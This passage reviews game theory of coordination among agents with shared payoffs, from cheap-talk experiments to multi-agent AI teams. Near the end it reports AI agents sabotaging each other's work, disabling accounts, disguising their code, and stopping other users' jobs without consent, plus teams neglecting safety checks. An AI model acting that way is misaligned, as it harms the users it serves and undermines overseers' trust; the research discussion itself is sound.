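Kim and Sobel prove that in two-player common-interest games with at least two messages, only the best payoff is stable under this process. The second step is the weak point, because nothing pushes the population towards answering the unused message with High. The population has to get there by chance, and the theorem puts no limit on how long that takes.

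Banerjee and Weibull (2000), in *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games*, show how a population can stay on Low in the meantime. Their stability test requires only that no small group of newcomers does better than the existing members. A population on Low passes if its members punish unfamiliar messages by choosing High with probability 1/3 and Low with probability 2/3. A newcomer who sends such a message then gets 2/3 on average against an existing member, whether the newcomer chooses High or Low. Existing members get 1 with each other. Wärneryd's argument rules this out by allowing only strategies without randomisation, none of which punishes newcomers severely enough.

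Intermediate outcomes can also survive. Suppose members pick one of n messages at random, then choose High if their messages differ and Low if they match. Their average payoff is 2 − 1/n, or 1.5 with two messages and 1.9 with ten. Banerjee and Weibull accept that drift could eventually eliminate punishment, since maintaining it brings no benefit, but they expect this only in the very long run. Hurkens and Schlag (1999), in *Communication, Coordination, and Efficiency in Evolutionary One-Population Models*, likewise find that when all players come from one population and must match actions, communication ensures efficiency only with some form of commitment.

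### What people do with messages

The main experiments on messages used games in which the players' payoffs could differ. The closest to an identical-interest game is the stag hunt in *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), where hunting hare yields the same payoff whatever the partner does. A hare hunter therefore has no reason either to mislead the partner or to be honest. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players chose stag 0 per cent of the time without messages, 53 per cent when one player could announce a choice, and 90 per cent when both could.

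Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton tested Aumann's objection by changing the payoffs in a game where both players sent messages. With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, both players hunted stag 70 per cent of the time. This fell to 19 per cent when a hare hunter got 9 if the partner hunted stag and 7 otherwise. When both players had announced stag, they chose it 96 per cent of the time in the first game and 50 per cent in the second. People were much less willing to rely on what they had agreed when there was a reason to lie, and players with identical payoffs don't have that reason.

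The objection doesn't always bite, however. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, ran three games of Aumann's type in Barcelona, with written messages from one player. The results were:

| | Both chose stag |
|---|---|
| **No message** | 16% |
| **Sender writes the message, then chooses** | 86% |
| **Sender chooses, then writes the message** | 38% |

In theory, the order shouldn't matter, because the receiver chooses without seeing the sender's choice. Farrell had guessed that it would. Someone who has already chosen hare can only be trying to influence the partner, while someone who hasn't chosen may still be deciding. Of the six groups in the last row, two played stag almost throughout, two soon settled on hare, and two were still mixed after ten rounds.

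Senders weren't simply keeping their word, because in a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message, they announced cooperation 79 per cent of the time and followed through about one time in ten.

Charness also tried Clark and colleagues' second set of payoffs with one-way written messages, and both players chose stag 84 per cent of the time. The low figure of 19 per cent may therefore be partly due to the use of two simultaneous messages, their being sent by computer, or the participants. The evidence is also mixed on whether two-way messages work better than one-way messages. Cooper and colleagues found that they did, but Anthony Burton, Graham Loomes and Sefton found 52 per cent coordination on stag with one-way messages and 34 per cent with two-way messages.

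Messages also help larger groups coordinate. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication* (Blume and Ortmann, 2007), groups of nine played a minimum-effort game for eight rounds, with Van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs. In eight of the groups, each player sent a number from 1 to 7 before every round, and everyone saw how many people had sent each number. By the end, most members were choosing 7 in six of these eight groups, and in none of the four groups without messages. Average earnings were about $7.60 with messages and $4.40 without, out of a possible $10.40.

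The messages seem to have worked by keeping up confidence. About 80 per cent of people chose 7 in the first round, whether or not they could send messages. In three of the four groups without messages, one person chose 1 at the start, and effort then fell quickly. But one group with messages also fell to the lowest effort, and it earned less than any group without them. Another group with messages stalled at around 4 or 5. In these two groups, many people announced 7 and then chose less.

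Each person in this game pays for their own effort, so someone who plans to choose 4 loses nothing if the others choose 7. If the group pooled its costs, that person would want the others to choose 4 as well, because everyone would share the cost of the wasted effort. Blume and Ortmann's groups therefore had a harder problem than a team with pooled costs would.

### Moving first in view of the others

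When one player moves first, the others can see that player's choice and don't have to rely on a message about it. In Hi-Lo, the second player does best by matching the first player's choice, so the first player chooses High. Players who use the Stackelberg heuristic reason as if they were playing this sequential version of the game.

With three agents choosing in turn, the reasoning starts from the last:

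1. If the first two have chosen A, the third gets 8 from A and 0 from B, so it chooses A. In every other case it chooses B.
2. If the first has chosen A, the second gets 8 by choosing A and 3 by choosing B. If the first has chosen B, the second gets 3 from A and 6 from B. It therefore copies the first.
3. The first gets 8 from A and 6 from B, and chooses A.

*Backward induction* finds the best outcome in every finite identical-interest game where each player sees all earlier choices. Each player picks the branch with the highest payoff still available, as a planner searching the same game tree would.

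The leader needs some, but not complete, confidence that the followers will respond sensibly. If each follower picks the wrong action with probability e, the leader's expected payoff is 8(1 − e)² + 3e(1 − e) from A and 6(1 − e) from B, so A is better as long as e is below 0.4. The followers don't need to guess what the leader will do or what the leader expects of them.

Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that even slight errors in how a follower observes the leader's move can remove the leader's advantage. Suppose a Hi-Lo follower misreads the leader's choice 1 per cent of the time and is certain that the leader will choose Low. A follower who sees High assumes it is a misreading and chooses Low. Knowing this, the leader does best to choose Low too. Both-Low is therefore an equilibrium again, however rare the errors are.

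It is fragile, though, because it depends on the follower being certain that the leader won't choose High. If the follower thinks beforehand that High is even 0.51 per cent likely, seeing High raises that probability above 1/3, and the follower chooses High too.

With two followers who respond at the same time, missing the move altogether does more damage. Suppose each follower in the three-agent game sees the leader's switch to A with probability s and otherwise stays on B. The team gets 8 if both see it, 0 if only one does, and 3 if neither does. Leading is worthwhile only if 8s² + 3(1 − s)² exceeds 6, which requires s above about 0.86.

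### Repetition with a little doubt

In a repeated game, a player can try to lead by choosing High for a few rounds and waiting for the other to follow, but ordinary repetition doesn't ensure that this works. If both players plan to choose Low in every round whatever has happened, a player who tries High gets 0 each time and the partner never switches.

Aumann and Sorin show that a small doubt about the partner can remove a Pareto-dominated equilibrium. In their model, two players repeat a common-interest game for many rounds, or for ever with future payoffs counting only slightly less than present ones. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton, which follows a fixed strategy instead of trying to maximise its payoff. The automaton responds to at most a fixed number of the other player's most recent moves, and players must give some probability to every automaton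 that repeats one action for ever. Aumann and Sorin prove that equilibria without randomisation exist, and that all of them give payoffs close to the best possible as the doubt shrinks and the game grows longer.

In Hi-Lo the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which both players always chose Low.
2. The first player chooses High instead, and keeps doing so. A player following the equilibrium would never do this, so the second player concludes that the first is an automaton.
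3. The second player tries out different actions to learn which automaton it is, finds that it always chooses High, and switches to High.
4. If this takes ten rounds, the first player gives up 10 and then gains 1 in every later round. In any game of more than 20 rounds, the first player does better than by choosing Low, so step 1 was wrong.

The doubt matters most here, because it gives the second player a reason to take High seriously. Short memory makes the third step safe. An automaton with a long memory might punish a single experiment for ever, so the second player might not dare to experiment. Aumann and Sorin draw the moral that people who want to cooperate must be willing to forget old grievances.

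The theorem doesn't cover equilibria in which players randomise. Its conclusion can fail for these equilibria even in a game where both players get 1 if each chooses their first action and 0 otherwise. This is probably partly because an unusual choice is weaker evidence when the partner sometimes varies their choice anyway. Aumann and Sorin leave open whether the theorem extends beyond two players.

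*Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1997) extends the approach to any finite number of players, with no limit on memory. Each strategy must be one a computer program could carry out, and each player has a small chance of running a different program from the one they chose. If enough programs are possible, the best payoff is the only equilibrium payoff that remains as that chance shrinks.

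Programs can be numbered, so a player can list those that would fail to cooperate in the long run. In each round, the player works out what the next program on the list would do and does something else, which rules that program out. After finitely many rounds, the programs left on the list are so unlikely that the other players conclude they are facing a cooperator.

Once one player has shown this, it is worthwhile for the next to do the same, and so on until the last player has good reason to join in. In the three-agent game, two agents would have to signal in turn before the third could be confident that A was right. The result fails with infinitely many players because there is no last player.

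Computability makes the list possible, and the random changes of program ensure that other players can interpret a surprising move. The result also assumes that players care only about their average payoff over an infinite future, so signalling can take any length of time without lowering that average. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a real team would recover.

### Taking turns to revise

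Roger Lagunoff and Akihiko Matsui found in 1997 that players who share one payoff will eventually settle on the best one if they are patient enough and revise their choices at different times. This holds in every *subgame perfect* equilibrium, meaning one in which players would choose well even in situations they don't expect to arise. The result doesn't require players to have doubts about each other.

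Suppose two Hi-Lo players take turns revising their actions, one player per round, and each keeps the same action until their next turn. A payoff one round later counts δ times as much as a payoff now, with δ between 0 and 1.

1. Suppose it is a player's turn and the partner is on High. Let v be the lowest payoff per round, suitably averaged, that any equilibrium gives from this position. The player can choose High, get 2 now, and leave the partner in the same position next round. Since they share all payoffs, the partner's future is also the player's, so v is at least 2(1 − δ) + δv. This means that v is at least 2, and both stay on High.
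2. Suppose the partner is on Low. Switching to High yields 0 for one round and then 2 for ever, which is worth 2δ per round. Staying on Low for ever is worth 1. If δ is above 1/2, both-Low cannot last.

The same reasoning works in the three-agent game if the agents revise in a fixed order. If they leave all-B, the team receives 3 in the first round, 0 in the second and 8 in every later round. The discounted average per round is 3(1 − δ) + 8δ², which exceeds the 6 from staying at all-B when δ is above about 0.83. Without discounting, the team loses 9 over the first two rounds and recovers it within the next five.

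Taking turns helps players leave both-Low because a player who switches to High is still playing High when the partner chooses. When players choose simultaneously, someone who tries High may have gone back to Low by the time the partner responds, and a partner who expects that will stay on Low. The players must also be patient. Those who alternate best responses look only at the next payoff, so they never leave both-Low.

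## Aligned AI systems and people working as a team

People on a team rarely want exactly the same thing, but a designer can try to give an AI system the same payoff as its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. An AI system is *aligned* with its principal if it pursues what the principal wants, and if their payoffs match exactly, the two are in an identical-interest game. The AI then has no reason to mislead the principal, and neither has a reason to abandon the best joint plan once they are following it. But sharing a payoff isn't enough for either to know what the other is about to do, or for the AI to know what the principal wants.

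### Assistance games

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the second problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a robot receive the same payoff, but at the start only the person knows which outcomes earn it. The robot has to learn this from what the person does. Researchers now often call this kind of game an *assistance game*. As in any identical-interest game, the best pair of strategies is an equilibrium, but worse pairs can be equilibria too. The strategies here include both how the person teaches and how the robot learns. An assistance game can also include several robots, as Emmons and colleagues note, and the robots then have to coordinate with each other too.

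Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a two-phase version. In the learning phase the person and the robot take turns acting, and in the deployment phase the robot acts alone. Many methods for teaching robots assume that the person demonstrates as an expert would, choosing whatever earns the most reward on each turn. The robot's best response is then *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring what someone values from their choices. But the expert's behaviour is generally not part of the best joint strategy, because an expert working alone ignores what the robot can learn from each act.

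An invented example shows how much reward a team can lose this way. A person files one letter while a robot watches, and the robot then files 100 more. Each correctly filed letter normally earns 1 point. The person wants the letters sorted either by date or by client, and the robot considers both equally likely. The first letter belongs in the same drawer either way, so if the person just files it, the robot learns nothing from it and has to guess. It then gets 50 of its 100 letters right on average, and the pair earn an average of 51 points. If the person instead takes a moment to write the date or the client's name on the first letter, that letter earns only 0.8 points, but the robot can file all the others correctly and the pair earn 100.8.

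Filing normally can still be an equilibrium. If the robot ignores the writing, the person loses 0.2 by adding it, and if the person never writes anything, the robot gains nothing by paying attention. A robot that assumes every act is the best one for the moment might well dismiss the writing as a mistake. If the robot would respond to the writing, the person would gain by adding it, and they don't only because they haven't thought of it. With a robot that understands language, the person could say "by client", but they would first have to realise that the robot doesn't know.

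### An assistant that waits to be told

Knowing what the principal wants doesn't settle how to work together. In this second invented example, a person either delegates broadly or gives close instructions, and an AI either takes initiative or waits. Both receive the payoff shown:

| | AI takes initiative | AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Person delegates broadly** | 10 | 2 |
| **Person instructs closely** | 3 | 6 |

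If the person delegates to an AI that waits for instructions, little gets done. If the person gives close instructions to an AI that takes initiative, the two spend their time undoing each other's work. Giving close instructions to an AI that waits for them is therefore an equilibrium, because the shared payoff falls from 6 to 2 if only the person switches to delegating, and to 3 if only the AI switches to taking initiative.

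Neither the person nor the AI needs much confidence in the other to leave the worse equilibrium. Delegating is better for the person if the probability that the AI takes initiative is above 4/11, and taking initiative is better for the AI if the probability that the person delegates is above 3/11. Habit can keep both probabilities below these thresholds. Suppose the AI has waited in all of their first 20 tasks, and the person predicts its behaviour from the whole record, as in fictitious play. If the AI now takes initiative every time, the person starts delegating only after 12 more tasks, when initiative makes up 12/32 of the record. This lowers the pair's total payoff by 36 over those 12 tasks. Once the person delegates, they gain 4 per task and are ahead overall from the tenth task onwards, but an AI that judged each attempt by its immediate result would have given up long before then.

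Training could strengthen the habit. A developer who tests the assistant with people as they behave now will find that taking initiative earns 3 and waiting earns 6, and so will train it to wait. People who then use the assistant will correctly conclude that it needs close instructions.

The person could end the coordination failure by telling the AI to go ahead without asking, and the AI can believe the person because they share the same payoff.

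However, a person may have a better reason than habit to keep giving close instructions. Suppose the AI will take initiative if the person delegates, but its goals differ from the person's with probability r. Delegating then yields 10 for the person if their goals match and −30 if they differ, while close instruction yields 6 either way. The average payoff from delegating is 10(1 − r) − 30r, which exceeds 6 only if r is below 1/10. A person who thinks r is higher than that is right to keep giving close instructions, and needs evidence about the AI's goals.

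### Would one agent gain by changing alone?

From the outside, a team stuck in a dominated equilibrium can look much like a team that is merely confused. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, use *miscoordination* for any failure by agents with the same clear objective to act together well enough to achieve it. That covers several problems with different remedies. The definition of equilibrium suggests a way to separate them:

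1. Do the agents rank the possible outcomes in the same way? If not, they have conflicting goals.
2. If they do, hold the other agents' policies fixed, including how they respond to messages. Could one agent raise the team's expected payoff by changing alone, using only what it knows? If so, the team isn't at an equilibrium, and the failure is a mistake or a plain mismatch.
3. If it couldn't, would it have been able to with a fact that a teammate had? Then the problem is missing information.
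4. If that wouldn't have helped either, would several agents have done better by changing together? Then the team is in a dominated equilibrium.

Some failures belong in two classes. In the filing example, the robot lacks a fact because the pair are in an equilibrium where nobody supplies it.

Hammond and colleagues produced a clear case of mismatch by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A vision model described each scene to both copies. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40. Either car could have fixed the problem by pulling over to the other side. Neither convention is worse than the other, so neither equilibrium is dominated. The cars needed a shared rule, or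 time to see what each other was doing.

### AI agents with one task

Experiments that give a group of language-model agents one job are better evidence of how aligned agents behave as a team than stag hunts, which can't settle the question because the players' payoffs differ. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several such experiments, all with the company's Claude models.

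The agents did best when they hardly depended on each other. In one experiment, 45 agents with the same prompt and a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They built tools and specialised, and those running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Separate agents without a forum found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, but their instructions limited them to the projects' core code. Within that code, the two groups found flaws at a similar rate per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both groups' results.

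A second experiment required agents to build on each other's work. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent proposed changes to the shared code in *pull requests*, which the team could merge into the main version. Swarms of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but closed few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. If one agent had stopped writing new code to resolve a conflict, it would probably have helped the team, so this looks like a mistake that one agent could have corrected.

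Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. This separation is a better candidate for a dominated equilibrium. If only one agent starts editing the others' files, it may just cause conflicts, but if all the agents did, the team might build something better. The experiment doesn't show that it would. Sonnet 5's agents shared files and also merged most of their work, yet every model produced poor games, with baffling interfaces and speeds that people couldn't play at.

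Other failures happened because the agents were too similar. When 30 agents started at once in an early version of the game experiment, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. This is a mismatch, because any one of the 18 could have avoided the clash by choosing another name. It is also the same problem as the two identical taxis, with more agents, and giving each agent a different number to put in its branch name would solve it.

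Anthropic also tested whether groups pool what they know. Four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, and the facts each held privately favoured the better one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with between 17 and 36 per cent for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly.

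The immediate problem in that case is missing information, but the case also shows that the test must be applied carefully. If all four agents vote for the worse option, no single vote changes the result, so an analyst who looks only at votes would call almost any wrong decision an equilibrium. But an agent can also change what it tells the others. If they would listen, it gains by speaking up, so the group is not in equilibrium. If they would stick to the apparent consensus whatever they heard, the group may be in a dominated equilibrium, where some agents don't listen and others don't bother to speak.

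*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents on 100 tasks in an online role-playing game. The agents had different skills and could coordinate only by chat. To make swords, for example, miners had to supply a smelter, which in turn supplied the smiths. Of the four main models, Gemini 3 Flash did best, ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and a version of DeepSeek R1. It completed 52 per cent of the tasks, and less than a third of its agents' actions contributed to a success. All four models were small or dated when the paper appeared, so the success rates are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

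The kinds of error may persist even as their rates change. Shu and colleagues sorted the communication errors in Gemini's chats and found that 38 per cent were out-of-date or redundant messages, such as a request for sticks to make a staff that a teammate had already finished. Another 16 per cent involved agents that mistook their own role or asked the wrong teammate for something. An agent could correct many of these errors by itself if it kept better track of its teammates.

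Skill at the underlying task doesn't guarantee skill at coordination. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Gouk (2026) found that GPT-5.4 earned a high reward for basic tasks in a survival game but much less for coordination. With no practice, Gemini 3.1 Pro performed nearly as well as agents trained on the game for a billion steps. Communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did.

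*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known catalogue of such failures. Six expert annotators examined seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure, in three groups: problems with the specification, misalignment between agents, and problems with checking the result. Misalignment here includes failing to ask for clarification and ignoring what another agent said, which can happen even when the agents share a goal.

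The catalogue can't show how many of the failures were dominated equilibria. A transcript may show that one agent ignored another's message, but not whether heeding it would have helped if no one else had changed their behavior. To find out, researchers would have to replay the episode with one agent changed, and then with several changed together. In the cases described in enough detail to judge, a single agent could usually have improved the outcome alone, or could have done so with a fact that a teammate had. Clear examples of a team stuck in a dominated equilibrium are hard to find.

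### Agents that serve different users

Agents can also fail together when each is doing its best for a different user. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each of several users a separate agent and had the agents share a resource. In one of their four settings, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a computing budget too small for all the jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 coordinator serving all the researchers achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they couldn't.

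These users have no common payoff. An agent that gives up computing time for another user's more important job leaves its own user worse off, so the test stops at its first step. Some of the agents' behaviour fits this conflict of interest. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it. Which outcome counts as best also depends on how the researchers weighed one user's jobs against another's, a judgement that is never needed in an identical-interest game.

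Conflict doesn't explain every failure. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent, which helped nobody. When groups placed a shared food order or booking, a user's special request nearly always went to the agent that completed the purchase, but that agent could see the message only about half to two-thirds of the time. This lack of information would hurt a team with one goal just as much.

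Agents in a clinic with a full calendar had to find urgent appointments for their patients. Sometimes the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls. In 80 per cent of those cases that Opus 5 missed, at least one agent eventually had all the facts, but nobody booked the patient in time. Direct messages didn't necessarily help, as Opus 5's agents succeeded 81 per cent of the time without them and 70 per cent with them, although agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes.

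*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares failures among agents that serve different principals with those that Cemri and colleagues catalogued. Some failures, such as ignoring another agent's contribution, appear in both sets. Others, such as never discovering that another agent has a useful ability, are missing from the earlier catalogue. That catalogue also includes losing the shared conversation history, which can't happen to agents that never had one.

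The most extreme conflict appears in Anthropic's experiments, where researchers assigned three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The copies sabotaged each other's work, disabled accounts and disguised their own code. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Each agent was carrying out its instructions, and no outcome could satisfy all three.

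### Prompts, roles and leaders

Researchers have tried many ways to improve these teams. The measures in the table differ from row to row, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. For group orders, the figures are the share of previously failed runs that succeeded when Paliskara and colleagues reran them.

| Change | Setting | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Set roles, or one agent as CEO** | Game building (Anthropic) | Poor games | Little difference |
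| **Fixed plan written by people, no messages** | AgentWorld, Gemini 3 Flash | 22.9% | 17.6% |
| **One agent reads every message and coordinates** | AgentWorld, Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| **Lead, stated priorities and one request dropped** | Code release, Opus 5 | 81% | 97% |
| **Firmer booking instructions** | Clinic, Opus 5 | 70.5% | 95.3% |
| **Only a lead can place the order** | Group orders, Opus 5 | 45.5% | 47.4% |
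| **No order until the agent has read its messages** | Group orders, Opus 5 | 45.5% | 73.1% |

Naming a lead achieved little by itself. Leads helped when they supplied something the team lacked. With the shared computing budget, a lead told to rank jobs by value did better than even the single coordinator in groups of four and eight users, though not in groups of sixteen. In the code-release setting, where four users' changes competed for limited testing time, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order of priority. For group orders, the problem was unread messages, and putting a lead in charge of the purchase did not address it.

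The group-order results also show that researchers would need many replays to classify a failure. Nearly half of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded on a second attempt with nothing changed, so one successful replay with a different agent proves very little.

Shu and colleagues' fixed plan failed for another reason, which is that the agents couldn't report delays or revise it. The plan specified what every agent should do, much as a planner's solution would, but some agents probably stalled while waiting for a teammate who had fallen behind. Choosing a good joint plan at the start is enough to coordinate a team in a one-move game, but a team on a long task has to keep coordinating as it works.

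Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether AI agents that behave safely alone also do so in teams. The tasks involved software, such as a system for detecting sepsis, and consulting proposals. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check for faults in the system as a whole, and more likely to ignore a fault or treat it as someone else's job. Having the agents discuss the work in a group chat or criticise each other's contributions didn't reliably help, but designating a safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification did.

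A team with truly identical payoffs should suffer little from this diffusion of responsibility, even though it resembles a typical coordination failure. Suppose there is a serious fault, that a check lowers the team's payoff by 1 and is certain to find it, and that missing it lowers the payoff by 100. If n agents can't assign the job and each checks with the same probability, the best choice of that probability leaves a (1/100)^(n/(n−1)) chance that nobody checks. That is 0.6 per cent with ten agents and stays below 1 per cent however large the team is. An agent that expected everyone else to neglect the check would gain by doing it. So if agents often leave serious faults unchecked, they are probably misjudging their teammates or treating their assigned part as their whole goal. A safety lead fixes either problem by making the check one agent's job.

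### Whether aligning each system is enough

Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning AI systems one at a time is not enough, for two main reasons. Systems each aligned with a different person can come into conflict if those people's interests diverge, and systems with the same objective can still miscoordinate. The fight over the program's language illustrates the first reason, and no improvement in following instructions would have removed it.

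The second reason is weaker, as Hammond and colleagues largely accept. They expect miscoordination, unlike conflict, to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. If agents want the same thing and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. A single announcement can be enough even in the three-agent game. But the agents have to notice that they need to coordinate, which may not be obvious in a new situation, and they need time to talk, which two cars in the path of an ambulance may not have.

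The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models work better in teams. Newer models merged far more of their code, and Mythos 5 was far better than the other models at pooling private facts. But Jones found no clear trend in the safety gap between single agents and teams. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' view that better models won't be enough, because even organisations of sophisticated individuals "can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed". That forecast was based on older systems and may prove too pessimistic about simple errors, such as repeating a finished step.

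A single designer helps if the designer foresees which conventions the agents will need. Anthropic's 30 agents had one designer and one underlying model, and 18 still chose the same name. Using one model makes it easier for agents to match each other. Gouk found that teams of different models made more progress on basic tasks than teams of one model but coordinated less well. This fits the low cross-play scores of agents trained separately. But copies of one model also repeat each other's mistakes, and large populations of copies can settle on conventions that wouldn't appear in a test of a few.

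A planner is the most complete solution because it removes the choice between equilibria. Single agents also often do well. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent workflows with a single agent under the same conditions, all using the older model GPT-4.1. At most one of the six was more accurate on average, and the other five were less accurate by 2.6 to 11.3 percentage points. If one agent can do the job, splitting it up may create a coordination problem for no benefit.

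Some jobs are too big for a single agent to handle alone. In AgentWorld, a single Gemini agent that took over every role completed only 29 per cent of the tasks, presumably because it ran out of turns. A team in which one agent read every message and directed the others still failed 40 per cent of the time, and Shu and colleagues attributed much of this to the difficulty of long-term planning and allocating resources. Agents that belong to different companies may have no planner they would all accept.

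A planner can't choose for the people on the team either. In the delegation example, a developer could replace every waiting assistant with one that takes initiative, which is the AI's part of the best equilibrium. Until people noticed and began to delegate, each pair would get 3 instead of 6, and users who judged the new assistant by its first week would have good reason to ask for the old one back.
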